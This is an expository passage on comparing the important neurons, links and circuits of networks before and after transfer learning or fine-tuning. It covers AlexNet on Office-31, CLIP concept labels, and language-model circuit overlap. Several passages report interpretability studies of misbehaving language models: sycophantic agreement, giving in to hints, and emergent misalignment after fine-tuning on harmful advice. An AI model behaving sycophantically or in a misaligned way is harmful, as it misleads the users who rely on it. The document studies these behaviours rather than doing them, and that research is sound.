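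The labels came from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that scores how well a word fits an image. For each word, Li, Jeong and colleagues compared CLIP's scores on the probe images with each neuron's highest activation on the same images. They counted a neuron as a detector for the word if the association between the scores and the activations was above a threshold. Earlier researchers had chosen this threshold by asking people to judge labelled neurons. A neuron can have several labels and can share them with other neurons. A hierarchy of concepts groups dog breeds under "dog" and dogs under "animal", so the analyst can compare the networks at any level of detail. As expected, the network trained on natural things had a much larger share of neurons for natural concepts.

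Other methods describe each neuron by a position in a space of concepts instead of by words. Dreyer and colleagues collect the image patches that most activate a neuron, convert each into a list of numbers with CLIP, and average the lists. To compare two networks, they match each neuron in the first to the most similar neuron in the second and average the similarities. As with other nearest-neighbour matching, the score can change if the two networks are swapped.

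In *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) build a space from one reference network by placing neurons close together if the same images activate them strongly. They then place each neuron of another network at the average position of the images that activate it most. If none of those images strongly activates a neuron in the reference network, they estimate the new neuron's position from related images. This problem is likely to be greater when the two networks come from different domains, because the neurons that can't be placed directly may be the ones specific to the second domain.

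Neurons that share a label can respond to different things in different networks. Both of Li, Jeong and colleagues' networks had neurons associated with "snorkel". In the network trained on artificial things, these neurons responded to diving equipment such as snorkels and oxygen masks. In the network trained on natural things, they responded to anemone fish, sea slugs and flatworms. The label fits both because snorkels and sea life appear in similar underwater scenes. Likewise, neurons labelled "sled dog" responded in one network to working dogs and their sleds, and in the other to huskies and malamutes, mostly photographed in residential areas.

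Conversely, two nearly identical neurons can get different labels if several words fit them almost equally well. Correlating the neurons' activations helps with both problems if the probe images separate the possible meanings. For "sled dog", the analyst would need pictures of dogs without sleds and of sleds without dogs.

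## A full comparison of neurons and links in two image classifiers

The Amazon and webcam classifiers come from *A Visual Analytics Framework for Explaining and Diagnosing Transfer Learning Processes* (Ma et al., 2020), an early attempt to compare neurons and links in one procedure. Its networks used the AlexNet architecture, and the target network started as a copy of the source network. The procedure shows its results in an interactive display where an analyst can inspect individual classes and layers, so many of the findings are single examples. Later researchers have found stricter ways to do several of the steps.

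### Selecting the neurons and links

The procedure goes as follows:

1. For a chosen class, compute each neuron's conductance on each image, meaning how much of the class score flows through that neuron.
2. Rank the neurons for each image and add up each neuron's ranks over all the images of the class.
3. Keep the 10 percent of neurons with the best rank sums.
4. Select the important links between layers according to how active they are.
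5. Run the target images through both networks and list each neuron's scores. Compare source and target neurons by the cosine similarity of their lists.

The rank sums in step 2 follow the Borda method. The 10 percent cut-off keeps about 10 neurons in a layer of 96 channels and about 26 in a layer of 256.

The selection of links is the weakest of these steps, because an active link doesn't always affect the output. A link's signal is the earlier neuron's grid of activations, filtered by the link's block of weights. The later neuron adds up the signals from all its incoming links and applies ReLU. If a neuron receives 3 through one link and −9 through another, the sum is −6, which ReLU turns into zero. Removing the link that carries 3 would change nothing, yet that link is more active than one that carries 1 to a neuron the classification depends on.

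Later methods for image models measure a link's effect more directly. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes one that multiplies activations by gradients. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, go further and test every link by intervention:

1. Take 128 images of a class that the model classifies correctly. Cut the object out of each one and let an image generator fill the gap with plausible background.
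2. Run both versions of each image through the model and record the signal on every link.
3. Take one link at a time and replace its signal with the one from the version without the object. If the model's preference for the correct class barely weakens, leave the replacement in place.
4. Keep the remaining links as the circuit for that class.

In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10 percent of the links preserved nearly all the accuracy on their class. Circuits found with an integrated-gradients version of edge attribution patching needed about ten times as many links to preserve as much accuracy.

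This method would also help with Office-31. Amazon's photographs usually have plain backgrounds, so a link that responds to white space can be very active without helping to recognise a calculator. Removing the calculator from the photograph changes that link's signal little, so the test is likely to discard the link. The test needs at least one run of the model per link. Żukowska and colleagues kept the number of runs manageable by treating whole attention heads and MLPs as the components. Testing every link between AlexNet's individual channels would take far more runs, so an analyst would probably have to narrow down the links with a faster score first.

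### The inheritance rule

Ma and colleagues match each neuron i in the target network to the most similar neuron in the source network, ν(i). They count an important target link from i to j as inherited if the link from ν(i) to ν(j) is among the source network's important links.

In the digits example below, target neuron 245 is closest to source neuron 54. If target neuron 245 has an important link to target neuron 12 in the next layer, and that neuron is closest to source neuron 12, the rule looks up the source link from 54 to 12. It ignores the source link from 245 to 12, even though fine-tuning started from that link's weights. The rule therefore checks whether the source network already had an important link between neurons with similar roles, rather than tracking how a particular link changed during training.

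Another limitation is that the rule starts only from the target network's important links, so it misses source links that fell out of use. To study forgetting, an analyst also has to apply the rule starting from the source network's important links.

Because ν maps each target neuron to its nearest source neuron, several target neurons can share the same partner. Suppose target neurons 12 and 19 are both closest to source neuron 12, and both have important links to target neuron 30, which is closest to source neuron 30. If the source link from 12 to 30 is important, the rule counts both target links as inherited, although the source network has only one such link. This may be right if one feature has split into two neurons, but it may also be a matching error that makes inheritance look more common than it is.

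Mutual nearest-neighbour matching, which Dravid and colleagues use, would remove such double counting but leave some neurons unmatched. A link with an unmatched neuron at either end should count as undecided, because counting it as new would introduce a different bias.

#### How matching errors compound

If the neuron at each end of a link is matched to the right partner with probability p, and the errors are independent, both matches are right with probability p². With p = 0.8, that is 64 percent. The errors may not be independent, since neurons that are hard to match could be concentrated in certain links, but the proportion must still lie between 60 and 80 percent. Under independence, the figure falls to 51 percent for a chain of three neurons and 41 percent for a chain of four.

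Now let q be the proportion of the target's important links that it really inherited. When at least one end has the wrong partner, the rule looks up an unrelated source link, which happens to be important with probability s. The measured proportion is then

m = p²q + (1 − p²)s

The table gives m for s = 0.1, which is an arbitrary choice.

| Each end right (p) | Both ends right (p²) | Measured, if all links are inherited | Measured, if half are inherited |
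|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 95% | 90% | 91% | 46% |
| 90% | 81% | 83% | 42% |
| 80% | 64% | 68% | 36% |
| 70% | 49% | 54% | 30% |

Neurons in deeper layers are usually harder to match, so we should expect matching errors to make measured inheritance decline with depth. For example, if matching is 95 percent accurate in an early layer and 80 percent accurate in a deep one, measured inheritance falls from 91 to 68 percent even if every link survived.

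For a fine-tuned network, comparing by index avoids the problem. An analyst can check whether the weights or importance of the link from 245 to 12 changed between the two networks. Using both methods would also help, because a link that appears in both networks by index but not by similarity probably connects neurons whose roles have changed. Independently trained networks can't be compared by index, so for them the inheritance rule depends entirely on the quality of the matching.

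### Domain discriminability

A neuron can be important in both networks and still behave very differently on the two domains. Ma and colleagues therefore calculate domain discriminability, which is how accurately a linear classifier can predict from activations whether an image belongs to the source or the target domain. The classifier chooses a domain by comparing a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. It is trained using only domain labels, not object labels.

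If a neuron that responds to white backgrounds has an activation between 8 and 10 on Amazon photographs and between 1 and 3 on webcam pictures, a threshold of 5 separates the two domains perfectly. For a wheel detector that responds equally to bicycles from both domains, a threshold would identify a picture's domain little better than guessing. If the source network depends on the white-background neuron to recognise calculators, this dependence could explain why it fails on webcam pictures.

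A low score is harder to interpret. A neuron that is never active can't separate the domains, so it also scores low, even though it isn't a useful feature that they share. The score is therefore only informative for neurons that also matter to the classification.

The datasets are also unequal in size. With 2,817 Amazon photographs and 795 webcam pictures, a classifier that always answers "Amazon" is right 78 percent of the time. Averaging the accuracy on the two domains lowers its score to 50 percent. Overfitting is another risk, because a first-layer AlexNet channel gives 3,025 numbers per image and there are only 3,612 images. With so many numbers per image, a linear classifier can almost always fit its training images, even if their domain labels are random. The score therefore has to come from images that the classifier didn't see during training, or from a channel reduced to a few numbers.

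Finally, the domains may contain different mixtures of objects. If bicycles make up a larger share of one domain, even a good wheel detector will help separate the domains. Computing the score within each category removes this effect, but it leaves far fewer images for the linear classifier.

### From Amazon to webcam photographs

In the Office-31 example, the early layers of the two networks had largely the same important neurons, with the same indices and similar ranks. The important links differed in the deep layers, and for one class that transferred badly, they already differed in earlier layers.

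The finding about early neurons is solid. It doesn't depend on matching, because neuron indices remain meaningful after fine-tuning. It is also unlikely to be luck, since two random selections of 10 neurons out of 96 share only about one on average. However, it is weak evidence that classifying webcam pictures requires these neurons. Fine-tuning on 795 images may have changed the early layers very little, so the target network kept using the features it already had. Removing the neurons from the target network would show whether it depends on them. Training a separate network on webcam pictures from random weights would show whether it learns such features without the earlier training.

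The change in deep links is plausible but much less certain. Neyshabur and colleagues also found that late layers changed most in fine-tuning, though they compared whole layers. Matching errors could produce the same pattern in links, as the table above shows. Even a real change may have little to do with webcams, because any further training can alter deep layers. A suitable control would be to fine-tune another copy of the source network on 795 new Amazon photographs, with the same settings, and apply the inheritance rule to that copy. The study reports no such control, chance baseline or pair of independently trained networks, so there is no way to tell how many changed links would be unusual.

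The study also reports results for a "Layer 7" that it doesn't define, though it lists only five convolutional layers. AlexNet's seventh layer is normally fully connected, meaning that each neuron has a single weight for each neuron in the layer before. A link there is a single weight rather than a block of weights between two channels, so it is difficult to compare how much the links changed in each layer.

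How much a network changes also depends on what it could already do. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) examines three vision transformers before and after fine-tuning on 200 species of birds. In CLIP's image model, many more neurons in the late layers came to represent natural things and organisms. The other two models hardly changed in this respect, possibly because they were already good at telling animals apart. We therefore can't judge how different Amazon and webcam pictures are in general from heavy changes in the deep layers of one AlexNet.

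#### Too few images per class

The claim about the class that transferred badly is the least certain of the three. Office-31 has 795 webcam pictures, or about 26 per category, compared with about 91 for Amazon. Changing a few of those 26 pictures can change a ranking based on them, and this alone can make one class look different from another.

Even much larger samples leave some variation. When Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for one class in one model from different samples of images, the circuits had Jaccard overlaps of only 0.6 to 0.8. They attribute this to redundancy, since several partly different sets of links may perform the same function. Their components were heads and MLPs. AlexNet's channels are much smaller, so they might well give less stable results. A difference between the source and target networks has to exceed this variation to count as a real one.

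*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep only the stable neurons. The method removes each image with a probability of 60 percent, selects the top neurons using the remaining images, and repeats this 1,000 times. A neuron stays in the circuit if it is selected in more than 95 percent of the runs, is left out if it is selected in fewer than 5 percent, and is otherwise undecided. The method works with any rule for selecting neurons, including one based on ranks for each image, as in the 2020 study. Because it reuses earlier calculations, it takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single selection.

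For the class "digital watch", the stable neurons responded to watch faces and dials. Many of the undecided ones responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in pictures of watches. These hand and wrist neurons could easily make two domains look different, because a shop may photograph a watch on its own while a webcam picture includes the person wearing it.

The stable neurons also worked better by themselves. In a ResNet-101, Anani and colleagues set all other neurons to zero and measured accuracy on images of the class in question. The best stable circuits used 34 percent of the neurons on average and reached 95 percent accuracy, while ordinary top-k sets needed 70 percent of the neurons to reach 83 percent. The complete network scored 78 percent. These figures somewhat overstate how well the circuits classify, since a network that labeled every image "digital watch" would score 100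 percent on pictures of digital watches.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that the decided neurons stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r images, where

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln d⌋

Here d is the probability of removing an image, τ is the required proportion of runs, and the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is only 1. To get r = 5 with the same τ, the analyst must remove about 89 percent of the images in each run, leaving about 3 of the 26 webcam images. The guarantee is very limited for a dataset as small as Office-31, but the resampling can still show which neurons depend on a few images.

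Anani and colleagues also repeated the neuron selection on unusual or corrupted photographs of the same classes. On most of these collections, the new stable circuits overlapped more with the original ones than ordinary top-k sets did. Since the network stayed the same, this suggests that some apparent differences between domains come from neurons whose selection was unstable from the start.

An analyst could check the claim about the badly transferring class by applying this method to all 31 categories, recording the layer where inheritance first drops, and seeing whether it drops earlier for categories with lower accuracy. Even a clear correlation wouldn't show whether the early drop caused the low accuracy. A category could transfer badly because its early links changed, or training could have changed those links more because the source network was bad at recognising the category.

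### From street numbers to handwritten digits

In the 2020 study's other example, a network trained on photographs of street numbers is fine-tuned on handwritten digits. Target neuron 245, for instance, was most similar to source neuron 54, and neuron 37 ranked 5th in the target network but 16th in the source network.

#### Neuron 245

In a fine-tuned network, we would expect neuron 245 to be most similar to source neuron 245. Its match with source neuron 54 may mean that its role changed during training, so that it now does what source neuron 54 did. But the two source neurons may also have been almost equally similar to it, in which case using a few different images could reverse the result. Reporting both similarities would show which explanation is right. If the similarities to neurons 54 and 245 were 0.91 and 0.90, the match would not be evidence of a change. If they were 0.91 and 0.20,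 it would be good evidence.

Comparing conductance adds another difficulty, because two neurons have similar lists of scores if they contribute to the output on the same images, even when they respond to different parts of those images. For instance, one neuron might detect the upper curve of a 3 and another the lower curve. Both would have high scores on most 3s and low scores on most 1s, so their cosine similarity would be high. Comparing the full grids of activations would distinguish them, because they are active in different places.

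So the example doesn't establish that neuron 245 took over the role of neuron 54.

#### Neuron 37

Neuron 37's change of rank needs no matching, but the size of the change is hard to judge. If many neurons have similar scores, a small difference in score is enough to move one from 16th to 5th place. The cut-off can exaggerate such a change. In a layer of 256 or 384 channels, both ranks are in the top 10 percent, so the neuron counts as shared, but in a layer of 96 or 128 channels only rank 5 is, so the same neuron would seem newly important.

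The type of image could also matter. If neuron 37 ranked 5th when the source network processed handwritten digits, the inputs alone would explain the difference. If its rank stayed near 16 on the same digits, fine-tuning would be the better explanation.

#### Changes of rank in later studies

Later studies have found similar changes of rank in larger models using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. The analyst can then compare features instead of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives an example in which the original model was shown a picture of a pirate ship. Its most active feature was associated with schooners, and the second most active with pirate ships. Fine-tuning kept both features but reversed their order. The training method was designed to favour features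 the model already had, so ordinary fine-tuning might have changed them more.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, counted such changes across 11 datasets. They adapted CLIP with MaPLe, which freezes CLIP's weights and trains only a few extra tokens that are fed in with the image and text. For each class, they compared the most active features before and after adaptation. The table shows the counts for four of the datasets, averaged over the classes used for training.

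| Dataset | Active before and after | Newly active | No longer active | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 (dishes) | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.9% | 87.3% |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 1.68 | 0.32 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 4.10 | 0.50 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

On flowers, adaptation raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, while the active features stayed practically the same. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly changed which classes the model associates with its features. Switching off the most active features of each class greatly reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, while switching off the same number of random features made little difference. When the original and adapted models were each limited to the same number of top features, the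 adapted model still classified more images correctly.

If AlexNet adapts in the same way, most of the important neurons could stay important after fine-tuning while the links from them to the classes change. That would fit the Office-31 example, where early neurons stayed the same but deep links changed. But MaPLe can't change any weights, which makes it much harder for new features to form. The sparse autoencoder also learned its dictionary from the original CLIP, so it may have no entry for a feature that only the adapted model has. Fine-tuning an AlexNet can change every weight, and the results on satellite images suggest that even a frozen model starts to use different features when the new domain is far enough from the old one.

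## Comparing the important connections of language models before and after fine-tuning

Most of the doubts about the AlexNet links came from matching neurons between networks. Researchers usually skip this step when they compare a language model with its fine-tuned version, because head 4 in layer 21 of the fine-tuned model, for example, started as head 4 in layer 21 of the base model. They can therefore score the components of both models on the same prompts and count the indices that appear in both top-k sets.

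These comparisons usually use units larger than a neuron. A node is a whole attention head or MLP, and an edge connects a node to a later node that reads its output from the residual stream. A head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values, so edges far outnumber nodes. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) count between 87,000 and 390,000 edges in three models with only a few hundred nodes each. Researchers normally score edges with edge attribution patching, often combined with integrated gradients.

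If c of the top k nodes are the same in both models, the node overlap is

J = c / (2k − c)

This is the Jaccard overlap for two sets of equal size, and edge overlap is the same calculation for edges. Two sets of 10 that share 8 members have an overlap of 0.67, and two that share half their members have an overlap of 0.33.

Rank correlation uses the complete list instead of the top k. Spearman's version is

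ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a part's ranks in the two models and n is the number of parts. It is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In a list of 390,000 edges, the few hundred at the top hardly affect ρ, so a high value is weak evidence that the most important edges stayed the same.

Neither the overlaps nor ρ can detect a uniform change in strength. If fine-tuning doubled every score, they would all still be 1. Regressing the fine-tuned model's scores on the base model's scores can detect such a change. A slope above 1 means that the connections have become stronger.

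### Strengthening an existing circuit

Some of a base model's circuits keep working after fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found 72 attention heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. In three fine-tuned versions, the same heads alone reproduced 88 to 97 percent of the full model's accuracy.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, on prompts that include an opinion about the answer. Late heads, which retrieve the answer, had almost the same effects in both models, with a slope of 1.01 between the two models' effects. Early heads, which carry the stated opinion, had a slope of 1.33. The ten early heads that were strongest in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051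 in the base model. Picking heads for their strength in one model exaggerates this gap, but probably only a little, because the ten strongest late heads showed almost no gap (0.118 against 0.117).

Fine-tuning can also strengthen edges. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared models with about 7 billion weights before and after further training on mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average edge score in most comparisons and spread importance more evenly over the edges. A model tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, showed no consistent change. But the study scored each model on solutions that model had written, so differences in the text may explain some of the change.

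### Keeping the nodes and changing the edges

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning seems to preserve circuits because researchers choose tasks that the base model can already do. The paper instead uses five kinds of arithmetic problem that Pythia-1.4B mostly got wrong before fine-tuning: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. Full fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 40 to 96 percent on multiplication and division and from 16 to 92 percent on sequences.

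The main experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Wang and colleagues extracted a circuit from the base model and from ten checkpoints during training, keeping the top 5 percent of edges each time. Earlier work had kept 1 or 2 percent, but on these harder tasks the circuit needed more edges to reproduce at least 70 percent of the model's performance.

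From one checkpoint to the next, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, relative to their numbers in the original circuit. For addition and subtraction, most new nodes appeared in the middle and later layers. Added and deleted edges were concentrated in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, under two other lightweight training methods, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. In every case the changes shrank as training went on.

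Wang and colleagues also used the edge changes to improve training, by giving larger LoRA matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 was 82.7 percent, compared with 77.5 percent when they gave the larger matrices to five random layers. The edge changes therefore probably aren't just noise in the scores.

The comparison between edges and nodes is less convincing. A node stays in a circuit as long as one of its edges does. By the usual way of counting, Pythia-1.4B has around 230,000 edges, so the top 5 percent is more than 11,000 edges among about 400 nodes, and few nodes can drop out. The change rate is also an average over consecutive checkpoints, so an edge that disappears at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts as two changes, even though it is in both the first and last circuits.

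The base model got most of these problems wrong, so its circuit largely shows how it produced wrong answers. We'd expect some edges to change when a model learns to do something new. In the box-tracking study, by contrast, the base model already had 66 percent accuracy.

### Reweighting the same heads

Pandere and colleagues studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. For example, a prompt states that Lionel Messi plays basketball and then asks for his sport. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, giving both versions the same tokens. They used 764 such prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. An attention head scored highly if a small change in its output moved the model between "basketball" and "soccer".

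| Model | Follows the false claim, base | Follows it, tuned | Head overlap | Top-50 edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Instruction tuning made the models much less likely to accept a one-sentence falsehood, but when the same falsehood came in a longer, plausible passage, the models accepted it in 88 to 100 percent of cases both before and after tuning. The head overlap is an average over two top-10 sets, one of heads that favour the prompt and one of heads that favour memory. Rank correlations for heads were 0.82 to 0.91 when the sign of the scores was ignored and 0.65 to 0.84 when it was kept.

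To check that these heads affect the answer, Pandere and colleagues removed the top five prompt-favouring heads by setting their outputs to average values. The share of prompts on which the base models followed the false claim fell by 31 percentage points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. In the tuned models it fell by 10, 12 and 34 points, but those models followed the claim less often to begin with. As a proportion of the starting rate, the falls in the base and tuned models were similar, at 46 and 38 percent in Llama, 64 and 55 percent in Qwen, and 95 and 92 percent in Gemma. Removing five random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by an average of 3 points or less.

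The memory-favouring heads had weaker effects, and in Llama removing them had no more effect than removing the most extreme of ten random sets. The rate moved in the predicted direction in all 36 interventions, which included amplifying heads. Each model contributes six interventions on the same two groups of heads, so these are not 36 independent tests.

The study concludes that instruction tuning reweights the circuit rather than rewiring it. This conclusion depends partly on a rule Pandere and colleagues set in advance. The rule classifies a circuit as reweighted or rewired by head overlap alone, and uses edge overlap only to divide reweighted circuits into subtypes. By the same rule, the arithmetic circuits would probably count as reweighted too, with changed edges, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

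There is also little direct evidence that a change in these heads' strength caused the change in behaviour. Pandere and colleagues gave each head an index from −1 (favours only memory) to +1 (favours only the prompt). On average, the index changed by less than 0.05 in every model.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin make a stronger case in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) that fine-tuning uses heads the base model already had. They studied models that abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In three models, resetting the outputs of eight heads to what they were without the hint reversed 69 to 92 percent of these switches, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8 percent. They selected and tested the heads over four types of hint.

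Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, the resulting model switched to hinted answers at least as often as a version tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight attention heads already identified in another tuned version of Llama reversed 54 to 73 percent of the new model's switches. The 200 unrelated examples seem unlikely to have built such a circuit from nothing.

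Copying the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into a tuned model barely changed how often it gave in. Those weights therefore don't explain the difference between the two models, and the heads probably receive different inputs from other layers. So a head's importance can change without any important change to the head itself. These results are for multiple-choice questions, and the same heads played only a modest role in free-form answers.

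### How the cut-off changes the verdict

Pandere and colleagues call an overlap above 0.6 high and one below 0.3 low. They based their verdict on the top 50 edges, but they also report other cut-offs:

| Model | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

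The overlap between the most important edges before and after fine-tuning is high in all three models for the top 10 edges, only in Llama for the top 50, and in none for the top 1,000. The paper describes the values for the top 1,000 as low, but they are all above its own threshold of 0.3 for low overlap. In Qwen, the two versions share 8 of the top 10 edges, 28 of the top 50 and about 520 of the top 1,000.

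With sets this small, one edge can change how a model is classified. With ten edges, sharing nine gives an overlap of 0.82, eight gives 0.67 and seven gives 0.54. Sharing one fewer edge would have taken any of the three models out of the high band. The models also differ in how closely the order of their edges matches, even though their overlap at the top 10 is identical. Rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives the most weight to the top of the list, was 0.83 for both Llama and Gemma but 0.53 for Qwen.

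Head overlap can also depend on how many top-ranked heads are compared. When Pandere and colleagues ranked Qwen's heads in a single list, the overlap was 0.82 for the top 10 and 0.54 for the top 20.

Other studies use very different cut-offs. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, keep 400 edges, and *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) keeps 1,000. Fifty edges are between 0.01 and 0.06 percent of the edges in Pandere and colleagues' models, while Wang and colleagues keep 5 percent. A study that finds edges mostly stay and one that finds they change can both be right, because they describe different parts of the ranking. Reporting each cut-off as both a number and a share of all edges would make results easier to compare.

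Tied scores can also inflate the overlap between two models' top heads, because software that always takes tied heads in index order may pick the same ones from both models. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found high overlap between the top ten heads of two models trained to predict steps in proofs, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

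### Why edges change more than nodes

With edge attribution patching, a node's own score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. Importance can therefore move from one edge to another without changing the node's score. Suppose heads P and Q both write to the residual stream, and later components X, Y and Z read from it:

| Edge | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| P to X | 9 | 9 |
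| P to Y | 8 | 7 |
| P to Z | 7 | 8 |
| Q to X | 3 | 3 |

Head P has a total score of 24 before and after fine-tuning, and it remains the most important head. The top two edges were P to X and P to Y before fine-tuning, but P to Z replaced P to Y afterward. The two pairs share one of three distinct edges, so their overlap is only 0.33, although no score changed by more than 1. If Y and Z have similar functions, the computation is practically the same.

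Longer lists also have more scores close to the cut-off, so with hundreds of thousands of edges, slight changes move many of them across it. Pandere and colleagues' results suggest that this happened often. In Qwen, 72 edges were in the top 50 of at least one version, but only 28 were in both. Of the 72, 65 pushed the output in the same direction in both versions, so most of the edges that entered or left the top 50 had not reversed their effect.

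An edge is also lost if either of its nodes is no longer important, so losses of important nodes compound in the same way as matching errors. Edge overlap can therefore be lower than node overlap even if fine-tuning never redirected an edge.

Differences in circuit size lower the overlap further. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuits produced by the same training procedure with different random seeds. On a task about who received something in a sentence, the median edge overlap was 0.53, even though 93 percent of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one. Size differences may also lower the overlap for box tracking. Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits afresh in the two arithmetic-tuned models and found 175 heads, roughly a superset of the original 72. If the 175 included all 72, the overlap would be 0.41 even though no head had been lost. Reporting the share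 of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one would distinguish an enlarged circuit from a replaced one.

Some changed edges may still be important. A new edge that scores far above the cut-off, from a head that previously had little effect, would be much better evidence of a new computation than a swap between edges ranked 49th and 51st.

### From instruction tuning to a change of domain

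Results on instruction tuning carry over only partly to a change of domain. Pandere and colleagues asked both versions of each model the same short factual questions, whereas scoring each model on its own domain would add the effect of different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how large that effect is by varying a task's domain, syntax or complexity while leaving the model unchanged. The top 5 percent of edges for different variants overlap by only 0.30 to 0.66 on average. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) likewise finds that the heads most important for reciting memorized text overlap less between domains than within one, especially in larger models.

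The attention heads that a model's circuits share before and after fine-tuning may not be specific to a task or domain. In Gemma-2 models, Li and Subramani found overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between the circuits for any two tasks when they counted whole heads and MLPs. When they counted individual neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19 for nearly all pairs of tasks. A head overlap of 0.60 to 0.82 between a model's circuits before and after fine-tuning could thus partly come from heads that the model uses for almost everything. Comparing whole MLPs would also miss any domain knowledge that fine-tuning stored by changing which of their neurons are active.

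*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) comes closest to comparing important parts across domains. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They scored 368 attention heads in each copy by transplanting the heads' outputs into the original model and measuring how far its internal state moved towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. Each pair of copies shared seven of their top ten heads (a Jaccard overlap of 0.54), and the rank correlations between their head scores were between 0.46 and 0.60.

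They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 39 to 23 percent for the medical copy, from 51 to 13 percent for finance and from 42 to 11 percent for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers left the rates at 34, 55 and 43 percent. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. It also measured a side effect that all three domains produced, so the copies might share far fewer heads for medical or financial knowledge.

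*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) compares Gemma-3-4B with MedGemma, a version of it trained for medicine. Adding the differences between the two models' main weight matrices to Gemma reproduced 97 percent of MedGemma's gain on medical exam questions. Of the component types tested separately, the MLPs reproduced the most. But they make up a large part of the update, and similarly sized random selections of weights sometimes did as well or better. The study therefore doesn't attribute the gain to any one type of component, and it doesn't examine circuits.

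*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared heads before and after training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. Supervised fine-tuning kept about 52 percent of the heads in the original circuit, and reinforcement learning kept about 68 percent. However, the supervised model's circuit contains 46 percent of all heads, so a random selection of that size would include about 46 percent of the original ones. The equivalent figure for reinforcement learning is 51 percent. The supervised result is therefore only slightly above chance, but the advantage of reinforcement learning is harder to attribute to chance.

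In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) found that comparing weight changes between two domains helped to identify heads that mattered for one of them, whereas the amount a head's weights had changed was a poor guide to its importance. They continued the pretraining of OLMo 2 models on mathematics, code, instructions or general text. Some heads changed a lot in every domain, while others changed mainly in one. When they restored heads to their original weights, starting with those that had changed least, the results were hardly better than with a random order. The results were much better when they ranked heads by comparing the change under mathematics training with the change under training on general text. With this ranking, they could restore up to 60 percent of the heads without a significant loss in quality.

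Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch in four models they fine-tuned for sentiment classification, question answering or translation. The layers whose attention patterns changed most were not generally those with the most important edges. They also found that training on one task tended to harm performance on another more when the two tasks had more of their important components in common. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance, so engineers can use the overlap between domains to decide which components to protect.

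## Telling real matches and real differences from chance

An overlap means little until the analyst knows how much would occur by chance, as with Qwen's heads before and after fine-tuning. The analyst also needs to know how much two networks differ when trained on the same domain.

### How much two random top-k sets share

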